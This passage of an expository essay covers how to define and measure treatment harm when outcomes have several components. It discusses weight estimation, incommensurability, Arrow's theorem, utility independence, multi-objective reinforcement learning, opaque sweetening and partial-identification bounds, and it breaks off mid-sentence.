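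The method worked well in simulations where its assumptions were true. With 100 patients, a true weight of 0.25 and doctors who chose correctly 80% of the time, the average estimate was 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.05. When doctors were right only 60% of the time, the average was 0.34 and the standard deviation rose to 0.24. With 500 patients, the average returned to 0.25.

Luckett and colleagues then studied patients with bipolar disorder, for whom antidepressants may relieve depression but can also trigger mania. The estimated weight on depression was 0.039 when they assumed that all patients had the same preferences, and averaged 0.334 when they let preferences vary. In a second analysis, with side effects in place of mania, three versions of the model gave weights of 0.601, 0.100 and 0.378 on depression. A point on the depression scale is worth about 1.5 points on the side-effect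 scale if the weight is 0.601, but only about 0.11 points if it is 0.100.

A more basic reason for doubt is that the estimated probability that doctors chose the best treatment was only 43% to 49% across the versions. Luckett and colleagues show that the data can identify the weight if doctors always do better than a coin toss. Although this condition isn't necessary, doctors who do worse than a coin toss are hardly even approximately maximising their patients' utility.

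In the simplest version, where the probability is the same for everyone, the fit depends only on how far above or below 50% the rate of agreement between doctors and the rule is. An estimate of 43% therefore means the method selected the weight whose recommendations doctors followed least often. Such a weight is hard to read as the doctors' view of what their patients wanted.

Doctors' choices also reflect habit, cost and what an insurer will cover. Medical insurance was one of the characteristics that could change a patient's estimated weight, but it may affect access to treatment more than preferences. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that all patients had the same weight. But in the analysis of depression and mania, none of the characteristics had an estimated effect as large as twice its standard error, so it remained unclear whose preferences differed.

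Every learned treatment rule had better average scores than standard care on both outcomes in both analyses, so the comparison with standard care does not depend on ω.

### What can carry a weight

A weighted sum assumes that more of each component is always better. Hedden and Muñoz, in *Dimensions of Value*, define a dimension of value as a genuine and distinct respect in which something can be good or bad, and that affects its overall value. Closeness to a healthy blood pressure qualifies, but raw blood pressure doesn't, because it can be too low as well as too high.

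Hedden and Muñoz use this definition to defend a principle called Strong Pareto: if one option is better on some dimension and at least as good on all the others, it is better overall. The philosopher Ruth Chang has argued that such an improvement can make things worse. A life that scores 50 for pleasure and 50 for meaning might be better than one that scores 100 and 50, because the second life is unbalanced. Hedden and Muñoz reply that balance should then count as a third dimension. If balance is scored as minus twice the gap between the other two scores, the lives become (50, 50, 0) and (100, 50, −100). The second is now worse on one dimension, so Strong Pareto does not imply that it is better overall.

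Balance could also matter because each further point on a dimension adds less than the one before. Hedden and Muñoz illustrate this by adding the square roots of the scores. On that view, (49, 49) is worth 7 + 7 = 14 and (100, 0) is worth 10. The exchange rate between dimensions then depends on the person's starting scores, so no fixed weight can express it.

Type 2 patients score (5, 6, 7) under standard care and (8, 5, 5) with the new drug. Both add up to 18, but the square roots add up to about 7.33 under standard care and 7.30 with the drug, so the drug now harms them slightly. Their efficacy gain counts for less because it is concentrated in one component.

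### Perhaps there is no exchange rate

Some philosophers doubt that exchange rates between some values exist, even in principle. They often call such values incommensurable or incomparable, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes that people use both terms in different ways.

The best-known reason for doubt is the small-improvement argument. Suppose a patient compares the new drug with standard care and, after careful thought, finds neither better. The manufacturer then improves the drug's efficacy by a tenth of a point. If the two options had been equally good, the improved drug would have to be better than standard care. Yet the patient may still find neither better, in which case the original options weren't equal, even though neither was better than the other.

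For type 2 patients, equal weights give a net change of exactly zero, and adding a tenth of a point makes it positive. If a patient's judgment doesn't change in the same way, no exact set of weights describes that patient's preferences.

Chang concludes that besides better, worse and equally good, there is a fourth relation, which she calls parity. Her argument starts from a much less effective version of the new drug that is clearly worse than standard care. We then improve it in tiny steps until it is as effective as the new drug. Chang thinks one tiny step in a single respect can't make two comparable options incomparable, so the new drug must still be comparable with standard care. If it is neither better, nor worse, nor equally good, it must be on a par with standard care.

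The argument about tiny steps resembles a puzzle about baldness. Losing one hair never seems to make a man bald, but losing enough hairs does. Critics therefore say that "better" is vague. They think there are borderline cases with no definite answer between the drugs that are clearly worse than standard care and those that are clearly better, so a fourth relation is unnecessary. Others think there is a definite answer that the patient doesn't know, perhaps because she has never lived with either outcome.

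Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl have argued that no two things are incomparable in value. Some of their arguments use the principle that anything good is better than anything that is not good. Risberg and Carlsson (2024) reply to those arguments and defend the possibility of incomparability.

A hospital doesn't need to settle which explanation is right, but the answer has practical consequences. More information or a better questionnaire might reveal the exchange rate if the patient just doesn't know it. Neither would reveal an exact rate if the values are on a par or the comparison is vague, because no such rate exists.

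### When a single component is hard to compare

Incomparability can also arise within a single component, which affects even dominance harm. Hedden and Muñoz imagine a life as a professor and a life as a journalist, where neither is better and the two aren't equally good. A slightly improved life as a professor is better than the original one but still can't be ranked against the journalist's. The table shows three options that affect three people.

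| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | journalist | better professor | professor |
| Person 2 | professor | journalist | better professor |
| Person 3 | better professor | professor | journalist |

Option A is better than B for person 3 and not worse for anyone, since each of the other two people has a life under A that can't be ranked against their life under B. Similarly, B is better than C for person 1, and C is better than A for person 2, again without being worse for anyone. A rule that prefers whatever is better in some respect and worse in none therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

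Dominance harm, as defined so far, reverses this rule by counting a person as harmed when they are worse off on at least one component and better off on none. This definition avoids cycles when every component is a number, because any two numbers can be ranked. When some results within a component can't be ranked, the definition should require the person to be worse off on at least one component and *equal or worse* off on every other. This removes the cycle but leaves more cases undecided.

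### Arrow's theorem with components in place of voters

Even if every component ranks the options perfectly, combining the rankings is difficult. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting method can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. D’Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, apply his theorem to components. Suppose there are at least three options and we know only how each component ranks them. The conditions are:

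- The overall ranking covers every pair of options and contains no cycles.
- The method works whatever the rankings on the components turn out to be.
- An option that is better on every component is better overall.
- The comparison between two options depends only on how the components rank those two.

Arrow's theorem then implies that one component dictates the overall ranking. If one option ranks above another on that component, it also ranks above it overall, regardless of how the two compare on the other components.

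A case with two components helps show why. Treatment A is more effective than treatment B, but B saves more money. A might cure cancer for an extra dollar or slightly relieve a cough for an extra million. The rankings are the same in both cases, so a method that uses only rankings must resolve both conflicts the same way. It can't call every such conflict a tie. If a slightly better version of A improved on both components but still cost more than B, both versions of A would tie with B and therefore with each other, even though one is better on both components. So the method must either always favor efficacy or always favor savings. Arrow's proof extends this result to any number of components.

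Each rule that avoids weights violates one of these demands. Counting components can produce cycles, dominance leaves many pairs of options unranked, and a priority order makes the top-ranked component a dictator.

Knowing the size of each change is not enough to escape Arrow's result. If nothing connects the units of different components, doubling the numbers for well-being while leaving efficacy alone must not change the overall ranking. A type 2 patient's gain of 3 and loss of 2 would then have to get the same verdict as a gain of 3 and a loss of 4, or of 400. We can escape the result with *unit comparability*, which lets us compare the size of a change in one component with the size of a change in another. That is enough for a weighted sum, even if we can't say whether a patient's level of well-being is higher than their level of efficacy.

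Hedden and Nebel say that people commonly draw this lesson from Arrow, but they themselves find it unappealing when applied to components. Comparing two people's welfare at least involves the same kind of thing, but comparing how much someone knows with how much pleasure that person feels seems nonsensical to Hedden and Nebel.

They also discuss a harsher theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya, which covers components measured on different kinds of scale, such as money in dollars and well-being only as a ranking. It assumes that we can't compare components across groups and that tiny changes must not cause sudden reversals. One group of components then decides everything, and the others can't even break ties. If that group included savings but not well-being, well-being would be irrelevant.

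Hedden and Nebel avoid the theorems' conclusion by distinguishing two ways the numbers can change. If every length in a table doubles, someone may have switched from inches to half-inches, or the objects may be twice as long. The theorems require the overall ranking to stay the same in both cases, but only the change of units leaves the underlying quantities the same. There is no general reason why the ranking should stay the same when a patient's actual loss of well-being doubles.

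They therefore propose working with quantities that include their units, such as 5 kilograms, instead of bare numbers. A hospital could choose a reference amount for each component, say $2,000 for savings and one grade of pain for well-being, then divide each change by its reference amount and add the results. Switching from dollars to cents doesn't affect the total, because the reference amount becomes 200,000 cents. This solves the rescaling problem that made every patient seem harmed.

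So Arrow's theorem doesn't prove that exchange rates are impossible. But Hedden and Nebel don't say which reference amounts are correct, and they allow that there may be no fact about which way of combining the components is right. A hospital that adopts such a rule has a consistent policy, but it should still explain to patients why it chose $2,000.

Walasek and Brown (2023) argue that if people have no universal scale of value, Arrow's theorem also severely limits how rational their individual choices can be. On this view, there may be no true weight, so inconsistent answers to a preference questionnaire aren't always errors in measuring one.

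### Harm when the weights are uncertain

A rough exchange rate can still be useful. A patient who can't say exactly how much a point of well-being is worth may still be sure that it is worth between half a point and one and a half points of efficacy. We can then call a treatment *robustly harmful* to someone if their net change is negative for every set of weights in the range. If it is negative for only some sets, the case is undecided.

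Set the weight on efficacy at 1, and write s for the weight on savings and v for the weight on well-being. A type 2 patient's changes are +3, −1 and −2, so their net change is

3 − s − 2v

The drug harms them when s + 2v is greater than 3. Because the formula is a simple sum, we only need to check the ends of each range. In the table, we keep s between 0.5 and 1 and try three ranges for v.

| Weight on well-being | Net change for type 2 | Verdict |
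|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.9 | +0.2 to +1.5 | not harmed |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | −1 to +1.5 | undecided |
| 1.5 to 2 | −2 to −0.5 | robustly harmed |

With the middle range, the other three types are easy to classify. Types 1 and 4 gain at least 3.5 and 2.5 points respectively, and type 3 loses at least 1 point. The drug therefore robustly harms 25% of patients and may harm up to 50%. Allowing every positive weight gave a range of 0% to 100%, so even a rough idea of the weights narrows the answer considerably.

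Robust harm also fits the small-improvement argument. If the drug gained another tenth of a point of efficacy, the middle range for type 2 would become −0.9 to +1.6, and the case would still be undecided. Robust harm can't produce cycles either, because if B is worse than A and C is worse than B for every set of weights, then C is worse than A for every set too. However, it leaves some options unranked.

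The range needs to describe one patient's values. If half the patients have a v of 0.6 and the other half 1.8, treating everyone as undecided hides that the drug is good for the first half and bad for the second.

A cautious hospital could treat undecided cases as harm, while one with few good alternatives might count only robust harm. A hospital could also ask the patient a narrower question. If an insurer pays for the drug, s drops out and the drug harms a type 2 patient only if v is above 1.5. She can then say whether losing two points of well-being would matter more to her than gaining three points of efficacy, without having to state a weight.

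## How chance changes the comparison of several outcomes

Suppose a hospital gives a point of well-being the same weight as two points of efficacy or savings. It still can't calculate the new drug's harm from a separate summary of each component. Those summaries are identical for the two versions of the drug example, even though type 3 patients bear the losses of both efficacy and well-being in the swapped version. The table gives the weighted sum of the changes for each patient type.

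| Patient type | Original version | Swapped version |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | +5 | +5 |
| Type 2 | −2 | +4 |
| Type 3 | −1 | −7 |
| Type 4 | +4 | +4 |
| Mean | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Net harm rate | 50% | 25% |
| Harm value | 0.75 | 1.75 |

The swap doesn't change the average, and it halves the number of people harmed. But the harm value rises from (2 + 1)/4 = 0.75 to 7/4 = 1.75, because one group now has a very large loss.

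The ranking of the two versions therefore reverses depending on whether the hospital compares the frequency or the severity of harm, and penalties based on them reverse it too. If the hospital subtracts the harm value from the average, as Richens and colleagues would with a harm aversion of 1, the original version scores 0.75 and the swapped version −0.25. If it subtracts the harm rate instead, as Li and colleagues do, the original scores 1 and the swapped version 1.25.

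The swap affects other rules differently. Dominance harm rises from 0% to 25% of patients, because type 3 now does worse on all three components. Harm falls from 50% to 25% under both the majority rule and the 2-point tolerance rule. Any-component harm stays at 100% because everyone still pays more. A priority order gives 25% in both versions, whether efficacy or well-being comes first, because here it depends only on a summary of the top component.

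Concentrating losses on the same people in this way can never lower the harm value, because it takes losses away from people whose gains could have offset them. The harm rate can rise or fall. If half of patients change by (+3, −2) and the other half by (−2, +3), then with equal weights everyone has a net gain of 1 and nobody is harmed. If the same gains and losses are distributed so that half of patients change by (+3, +3) and the other half by (−2, −2), the second half are harmed.

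Knowing how strongly the components vary together may not settle the harm rate either. For a single outcome, Li and colleagues use a formula that suits bell curves:

Harm rate = Φ(−m/s)

where m is the average change, s is its standard deviation and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. In the drug example, the swap raises s from about 3.0 to 4.9, so the formula would predict a rise in the harm rate from 31% to 38%. The true rate falls from 50% to 25%. Four types of patient are nothing like a bell curve, of course, but real patients may also fall into a few distinct groups.

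### When separate summaries are enough

Decision theorists worked out in the 1960s when someone can safely ignore how components occur together. The classical result goes back to Peter Fishburn's 1965 paper *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, and Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa made it a standard part of decision analysis in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). A person's utility is additive if it is a sum of separate utilities, one for each component:

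u(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

The result is that utility has this form exactly when the person is indifferent between any two gambles with the same marginal distributions.

Two treatments illustrate the condition. The all-or-nothing treatment gives an even chance of (4, 4) or (0, 0), and the either-or treatment gives an even chance of (4, 0) or (0, 4). Under both, each component is equally likely to be 4 or 0, so their marginal distributions match. If a patient is indifferent between them, then

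u(4, 4) + u(0, 0) = u(4, 0) + u(0, 4)

If the same holds for every pair of values x and y in place of the two 4s, we can rearrange it as

u(x, y) = u(x, 0) + [u(0, y) − u(0, 0)]

The first term depends only on x and the bracket only on y, so the utility is additive. The converse follows because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The argument assumes that every combination of the components is possible.

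Many patients would not be indifferent between the two treatments. Someone who prefers the either-or treatment, which guarantees them something, is *correlation averse*. They would give up the chance of getting both good results to avoid the risk of getting both bad ones. Someone else may prefer the all-or-nothing treatment because neither component is worth much without the other, as when extra years are of little use to a person too ill to enjoy them. The table gives the average utility of each treatment for four utility functions.

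| Utility | All-or-nothing | Either-or |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 4 | 4 |
| √(x + y) | 1.41 | 2 |
| the smaller of x and y | 2 | 0 |
| x × y | 8 | 0 |

The square root is correlation averse, and the last two functions are the opposite.

When additivity fails, a hospital doesn't have to give up on separate scores altogether. Fishburn and Keeney (1975), in *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications*, derive other ways of combining utilities for single components, including a multiplicative form. A simple example is

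u(x, y) = x + y + kxy

If k is zero, the utility is additive, and if k is negative, the person is correlation averse. With k = −0.1, the all-or-nothing treatment has an average utility of 3.2 and the either-or treatment still has 4. One more question about a choice between two gambles like these would be enough to estimate k. But the formula fails for extreme scores. With k = −0.1 and y above 10, an increase in x lowers utility. Fishburn and Keeney show more generally that if utility has no upper or lower limit, either some preferences reverse in this way or the additive form must hold.

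The swap left the average net change at 1.5 because that measure is additive. The harm value is not additive, since it counts a person's losses only to the extent that they exceed that person's gains. A hospital that subtracts a multiple of the harm value therefore becomes correlation averse about the *changes* its patients experience, even if each patient's own utility is a plain sum. Subtracting a multiple of the harm rate does not consistently have this effect.

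### Averaging before or after applying the utility

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where software learns policies that serve several goals, have to decide when to turn a vector into a single number. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes two options:

Utility of the average = u(E[X])

Average of the utility = E[u(X)]

Researchers call the first *scalarised expected returns* and the second *expected scalarised returns*. The two are equal when u is a weighted sum, but otherwise different policies can maximise them.

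Suppose a patient's utility equals the smaller of their two outcome values, and they can choose between a sure (1, 1) and the either-or treatment, which gives (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability. The treatment's average outcome is (2, 2), which has a utility of 2. But each of its possible results has a utility of 0, so its average utility is 0. The sure result has a utility of 1. The either-or treatment therefore ranks higher if we average the outcomes before calculating utility, and lower if we calculate utility first.

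If standard care guarantees the outcome (1, 1), the either-or treatment doubles the average of each component but harms every patient, because each patient's utility falls from 1 to 0.

Röpke (2026), in *Thinking in Trade-Offs*, a dissertation on multi-objective learning, gives a similar example in which a patient wants a balance of efficacy and comfort, so utility is the product of the two scores. Treatment A gives an even chance of (1, 0) or (0, 1), and treatment B always gives (0.45, 0.45). A has a higher average on each score, 0.5 compared with 0.45, but its average utility is 0, compared with about 0.2 for B. Röpke concludes that B is better because the patient has the treatment only once. *Multi-Objective Coordination Graphs for the Expected Scalarised Returns with Generative Flow Models* (2022) likewise recommends averaging the utility when a person's utility comes from a single run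 of the policy.

A decision made once per person therefore calls for the average of the utility. This holds even if a hospital repeats the decision for 1,000 patients, because the either-or treatment would leave about 500 of them with (4, 0), about 500 with (0, 4), and none with (2, 2). Repetition supports using the utility of the average only when the results accumulate for the same person. If a migraine drug brings relief on some days and alertness on others, and the patient cares about her totals for the year, the utility of the average describes her situation well. It can also suit the hospital's own budget, which pools costs across patients.

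The mistake is easy to make with quality-adjusted life years, which multiply length of life by its quality. Suppose half of the patients on one treatment live 10 years at a quality of 0.9 and the other half live 2 years at 0.5. On a second treatment, half live 10 years at 0.5 and half live 2 years at 0.9. Both treatments average 6 years and a quality of 0.7, and multiplying these averages gives 4.2 for each. If we multiply years by quality for each patient and then average, the first treatment gives (9 + 1)/2 = 5 and the second gives (5 + 1.8)/2 = 3.4.

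All the measures of harm to individuals follow the second order, since they classify each person's change before averaging. Interventionist harm does too if the hospital calculates the utility of each possible result before taking the expectation.

### Comparing whole distributions

The hospital needs a utility function to calculate average utility, and it may not have one. It may still be able to rule out some treatments by comparing their outcome distributions directly.

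With a single outcome, the usual tool is *stochastic dominance*. One gamble dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of the outcome, and more likely to reach some level. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) illustrates this with a coin flip. One gamble pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails, and the other pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails. The first dominates, since an even chance of $4 or $2 is better than an even chance of $3 or $1.

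On tails, however, the first gamble pays a dollar less than the second would have. Choosing the first gamble therefore has a counterfactual harm rate of 50% when the second is the baseline, even though the first is stochastically dominant. This is possible because counterfactual harm depends on which prize goes with which side of the coin, which stochastic dominance does not take into account.

There is more than one version of the idea for vectors. The standard version uses targets. A target is a set of vectors that also includes every vector at least as good as one of its members, such as "at least 4 on both components" or "at least 4 on at least one component". One treatment dominates another if it is at least as likely to hit each target. The all-or-nothing treatment has a 50% chance of hitting the first target, and the either-or treatment has no chance. The all-or-nothing treatment also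 has a 50% chance of hitting the second target, but the either-or treatment is certain to hit it. Neither treatment dominates the other, which seems right, since reasonable patients disagree about them.

A theorem that Volker Strassen proved in 1965 connects this version to harm. One treatment is at least as likely as another to hit each target if and only if we could pair their results so that the first treatment is at least as good on every component in every pair. But the pairing need not match what would happen to any real patient. In the coin example, we can pair $4 with $3 and $2 with $1, while the coin pairs $2 with $3.

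Röpke uses a weaker version that is easier to compute. It compares the chance that a result falls at or below a given threshold on every component at once, and the dominant treatment must never have the higher chance. Röpke's example has three treatment plans, each with two equally likely results for efficacy and comfort:

- Plan A: (0.85, 0.45) or (0.45, 0.85)
- Plan B: (0.80, 0.40) or (0.40, 0.80)
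- Plan C: (0.95, 0.35) or (0.35, 0.95)

Plan A dominates plan B, so the doctor can drop B. Neither A nor C dominates the other, so the doctor should offer both.

But the weaker version isn't neutral between patients. The all-or-nothing treatment has a 50% chance of scoring 0 on both components, while the either-or treatment has no such chance. The either-or treatment also does at least as well at every other threshold, so it dominates under the weaker version. A patient who multiplies the two components would strongly prefer the all-or-nothing treatment. Röpke gives a similar counterexample. He says he learned of the standard version only after finishing the work, but kept the weaker one partly because it excludes more policies.

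Researchers use these comparisons to build a shortlist of policies for a person whose utility function is unknown. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes et al., 2021) introduced the first such list for people who care about the average of their utility, which contains every policy whose distribution no other policy dominates. Röpke's *distributional undominated set* excludes a policy only if another policy dominates it in the weaker sense and also has a strictly better marginal distribution for at least one component. The either-or treatment would not exclude the all-or-nothing treatment under this rule, because their marginal distributions are identical.

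A smaller list, the *convex distributional undominated set*, also excludes any policy dominated by a random mixture of other policies. Röpke compares it with the Pareto front, which keeps a policy unless another policy's average vector is better on one component and at least as good on the rest. The table adapts his example.

| Policy | Results | Average | Pareto front | Convex set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
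| 1 | always (5, 1) | (5, 1) | yes | yes |
| 2 | always (1, 5) | (1, 5) | yes | yes |
| 3 | (1, 3) or (3, 1), equally likely | (2, 2) | yes | no |
| 4 | (1, 10) with 49% chance, otherwise (1, 0) | (1, 4.9) | no | yes |

Policy 3 is on the Pareto front because neither of the first two policies beats its average on both components. But tossing a coin between policies 1 and 2 dominates it, so anyone in the class Röpke considers would prefer at least one of those two to policy 3. Policy 4 has a slightly lower average than policy 2, but only policy 4 offers a chance of getting 10. Someone who values the square of the second component would give policy 4 49 points and policy 2 25. The larger distributional undominated set contains all four policies.

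In a simulated problem, Röpke found that people shown only the Pareto front could miss policies that were much better for them. For someone whose utility is the product of the two components, the best policy on the front had an average utility of 34.87, while a policy outside the front averaged 49.59. For someone who cares about the smaller component, the figures were 5.37 and 6.49.

Röpke's guarantee that the list contains the best policy doesn't cover either of these people. He proves it for two components and for people he calls multivariate risk-averse, meaning that an improvement in one component is worth no more to them when the other is high than when it is low. This is correlation aversion, with indifference allowed. He describes such people as preferring balanced outcomes, but people who multiply the components or take the smaller one also want balance, and they value an improvement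 *more* when the other component is high. In the earlier table, wanting a balance between the two components of one result and wanting to avoid a result that is bad on both led to opposite choices.

### A coin flip between outcomes nobody can rank

Distributions can also conflict with dominance harm. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, starts from the same kind of preferences as the small-improvement argument. A patient who has them might be unable to rank (4, 0) against (0, 4), or against (0, 4.1). Now suppose a coin flip decides the results of two treatments, P and Q:

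| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| P | (4, 0) | (0, 4) |
| Q | (0, 4.1) | (4.1, 0) |

With Q as the baseline, choosing P causes no dominance harm, because P is better on the first component and worse on the second on heads, and the reverse on tails. Yet Q dominates P even under the strict, standard version of stochastic dominance, because P gives an even chance of (4, 0) or (0, 4), while Q gives an even chance of the same two results with a tenth of a point added.

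Philosophers call this puzzle *opaque sweetening*. One side holds that a rational person may refuse to prefer Q, because they know that once the coin has landed they won't prefer Q's result to P's. Francis and Gustafsson discuss two defenses of this view. The first is that we may always adopt the attitude we know we would have with full information. The second is that gambles matter only for the results they bring, and Q is certain not to bring a result the person prefers to P's.

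A reply to the first defence uses two gambles on a coin flip, one that pays a small bonus on heads and another that pays the same bonus on tails. Everyone knows they will prefer one gamble's result to the other's after the flip, but they should still be indifferent before it. Similarly, someone who could bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet knows that one of the bets would turn out better than not betting, but this can't be a reason to bet when the odds are poor. Defenders would have to explain why we may adopt our informed selves' lack of preference but not these other attitudes.

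The second defence depends on how we count cases in which neither result is preferable. If we treat them as neutral, we should prefer a gamble that is better on some throws and worse on none. Francis and Gustafsson show that this rule produces a cycle with the same pattern as the cycle of professors and journalists.

They suggest looking at the reasons behind each result instead. In their example, a career in law pays better, and a career in poetry is more fulfilling. One gamble gives law on heads and poetry on tails. The other gives poetry on heads and law on tails, plus a dollar whichever way the coin lands. The two gambles are equally good for fulfilment, but the second is better for money. For treatments P and Q, P is ahead by 4 on heads and behind by 4.1 on tails in the first component. In the second component, P is behind by 4.1 on heads and ahead by 4 on tails. Q is therefore slightly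 better in both components.

Weighing one component at a time ignores the correlation between components. That is safe here because Q dominates P for anyone who wants more of each component. It is less safe in another of the paper's examples, a choice between a job with $160,000 and 35 days of holiday and a gamble with equal chances of $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. Taking the gamble causes no dominance harm compared with the fixed offer, although it lowers both average pay and average holiday. Someone who values every extra dollar the same, and every extra day the same, should refuse it. But the gamble is the only way to get $200,000, so stochastic dominance doesn't rule it out for everyone.

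### The case for ignoring the coin

Francis and Gustafsson also argue directly that Q is better. They add a third treatment, here called P′, that gives (0, 4) on heads and (4, 0) on tails. Q is better than P′ whichever way the coin lands. P′ is P with heads and tails swapped, so if the patient is indifferent between P and P′, Q must also be better than P.

An opponent will ask why the patient should be indifferent between P and P′ when (4, 0) and (0, 4) can't be ranked. The answer uses a third result, (0, 0), which is no better than either on any component. Swapping (4, 0) and (0, 0) between two equally likely states shouldn't matter, because those two results are easy to compare, and the same is true of (0, 4) and (0, 0). The table shows four gambles over three equally likely states.

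| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | (0, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 0) | (0, 4) | (4, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 4) | (0, 0) | (4, 0) |
| 4 | (0, 4) | (4, 0) | (0, 0) |

Each gamble differs from the one before by an exchange that involves (0, 0), so the patient should be indifferent between all four. But the first and last gambles differ only in that (4, 0) and (0, 4) are swapped. Both give (0, 0) in state 3, so we can ignore that state, which leaves the choice between P and P′.

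This argument relies on transitivity and on the *sure-thing principle*, which lets us ignore states in which two gambles have the same result. Someone who wants to permit P has to reject one of these or deny that even the simple exchanges are harmless. Doody's *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* similarly concludes that any plausible decision theory for people with incomplete preferences will violate transitivity if it includes the principle that we shouldn't prefer one option to another that never does worse. Violating transitivity exposes these people to a money pump, but Doody adds that their incomplete preferences already do, so this may not persuade them. *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) also favours stochastic dominance. *Hard Choices Made Harder* uses the puzzle to develop an impossibility result on which no decision theory can satisfy a handful of plausible conditions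 together.

People who give extra weight to counterfactual losses may reject the simple exchanges, because they care which result replaces which. They already reject stochastic dominance in the $4 and $2 gamble, where all the outcomes are easy to compare. The case for Q is stronger for a hospital that uses only dominance harm. Choosing Q with P as the baseline causes no dominance harm either, so the hospital's rule gives no reason to avoid Q, which has the better distribution.

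The puzzle also affects robust harm, which requires a net loss under every set of weights in a range. If the second component has weight 1 and the first has a weight w between 0.5 and 1.5, choosing P over Q produces a net change of 4w − 4.1 on heads and 4 − 4.1w on tails. Each change can be positive or negative within the range, so P robustly harms nobody. But the two changes add up to −0.1(w + 1), which is always negative, so at least one is a loss whatever the weight. If the coin stands for two equally common types of patient, P harms at least half of the patients under every set of weights.

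A hospital that classifies each patient first and then counts the robustly harmed will report a rate of 0%. It should calculate the harm rate separately for each set of weights, then take the lowest and highest rates, which here are 50% and 100%.

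## What data can reveal about harm across outcomes

We could calculate harm rates for P and Q because the table gave the results of both treatments for each side of the coin. A hospital has no such table, because each patient receives only one treatment.

### What a perfect trial leaves out

A randomised trial that records every component for every patient, and is so large that sampling error is negligible, identifies the joint distribution of the components under each treatment. In the drug arm, researchers see each patient's efficacy and well-being together, so they learn what share of patients would do well on both, on one or on neither if everyone took the drug. They learn the same about standard care from the other arm. But no patient is in both arms, so the trial does not identify *cross-world dependence*, which is how one person's outcomes under two treatments are related.

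Suppose half the patients on standard care score (4, 6) for efficacy and well-being, and the other half score (6, 4). On the drug, half score (5, 7) and half score (7, 5). The table shows two ways to match these results.

| Standard care | Drug, first match | Change | Drug, second match | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 6) | (5, 7) | (+1, +1) | (7, 5) | (+3, −1) |
| (6, 4) | (7, 5) | (+1, +1) | (5, 7) | (−1, +3) |

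Nobody loses anything in the first match, and everybody is worse off on one component in the second. Patients could also follow the two patterns in any proportion, so the any-component harm rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. But net harm with equal weights must be 0%, because every patient totals 10 on standard care and 12 on the drug.

Kallus proves that such exceptions are rare. For a single outcome with two values, such as survival, the data identify the harm rate only if, in every group of patients with the same recorded characteristics, at least one of the two treatments gives everyone the same outcome. Otherwise, the data give only a range.

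### The range for a single outcome

Suppose 60% of patients recover on standard care and 70% recover on the drug. The drug harms the patients who would recover on standard care but not on the drug. Write p₀ for the recovery rate on standard care and p₁ for the rate on the drug. The harm rate cannot exceed p₀, because everyone the drug harms would recover on standard care. It also cannot exceed 1 − p₁, because none of them recover on the drug. And if p₀ is larger than p₁, the drug must harm at least the difference. So

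max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ harm rate ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

Here the harm rate is between 0% and 30%. Kallus shows that no tighter range is possible from these two recovery rates alone.

Recorded characteristics can narrow the range. In the next table, half the patients have a mild form of the illness and half have a severe form.

| Patients | Recover on standard care | Recover on the drug | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
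| Mild | 95% | 90% | 5% to 10% |
| Severe | 25% | 50% | 0% to 25% |
| All | 60% | 70% | 2.5% to 17.5% |

It is now certain that the drug harms some patients with mild illness, which the overall recovery rates did not show. If the hospital gives it only to severe patients, the recovery rate rises to 72.5% and the harm rate falls to between 0% and 12.5%. Kallus points out that if a policy gives each group the treatment with the better average result, data can never prove that the policy harms anyone. Data can rarely prove that such a policy harms no one, either.

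Similar reasoning works for outcomes with many values. If 30% of patients score 5 or less on the drug and only 10% do on standard care, the drug must lower the scores of at least 20% of patients from above 5 to 5 or below. The lower limit on the harm rate is the largest such gap at any threshold. The upper limit is 100% minus the largest gap in the other direction, because at least that share of patients must score higher on the drug. Statisticians call these limits *Makarov bounds*. A weighted sum of outcomes is a single number, so a hospital that has already chosen its weights can use these bounds for net harm.

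### Combining components

Any-component harm is harder because it depends on whether the same people suffer several losses. Suppose the drug lowers efficacy for 25% of patients and well-being for 25%, and leave savings aside. If these are the same patients, the any-component harm rate is 25%. If they are different patients, it is 50%. In general,

largest component harm rate ≤ any-component harm rate ≤ sum of component harm rates

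The original drug example is at the top of this range (50%), and the swapped version, where type 3 bears both losses, is at the bottom (25%).

The harm rate for each outcome is usually known only as a range. If the rate is between 0% and 30% for efficacy and between 15% and 35% for well-being, we can conclude from these ranges only that between 15% and 65% of patients are worse off on at least one of the two.

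Analysing the components together can give much narrower bounds. Suppose standard care is the either-or treatment, which gives (4, 0) or (0, 4), and the new drug is the all-or-nothing treatment, which gives (4, 4) or (0, 0). The marginal distributions match, so each component harm rate could be anything from 0% to 50%, and the marginals alone would allow any-component rates from 0% to 100%. But patients who score (4, 4) on the drug can't have lost anything, and patients who score (0, 0) must have lost four points on one component, whichever result standard care would have given. The drug therefore harms exactly half of patients.

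Strassen's theorem gives the general lower limit on the any-component harm rate. The limit is the largest amount, across all targets such as "at least 4 on at least one component", by which the chance of reaching the target under standard care exceeds the chance under the drug. In this example, all patients reach that target under standard care and half reach it under the drug, so the limit is 50%.

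### Assuming a correlation

A hospital that wants one figure instead of a range has to make an assumption about cross-world dependence. Li and colleagues use a *copula*, a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one. For patients with similar characteristics, the common Gaussian copula leads to the formula already tried on the drug example, Φ(−m/s), where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the change and

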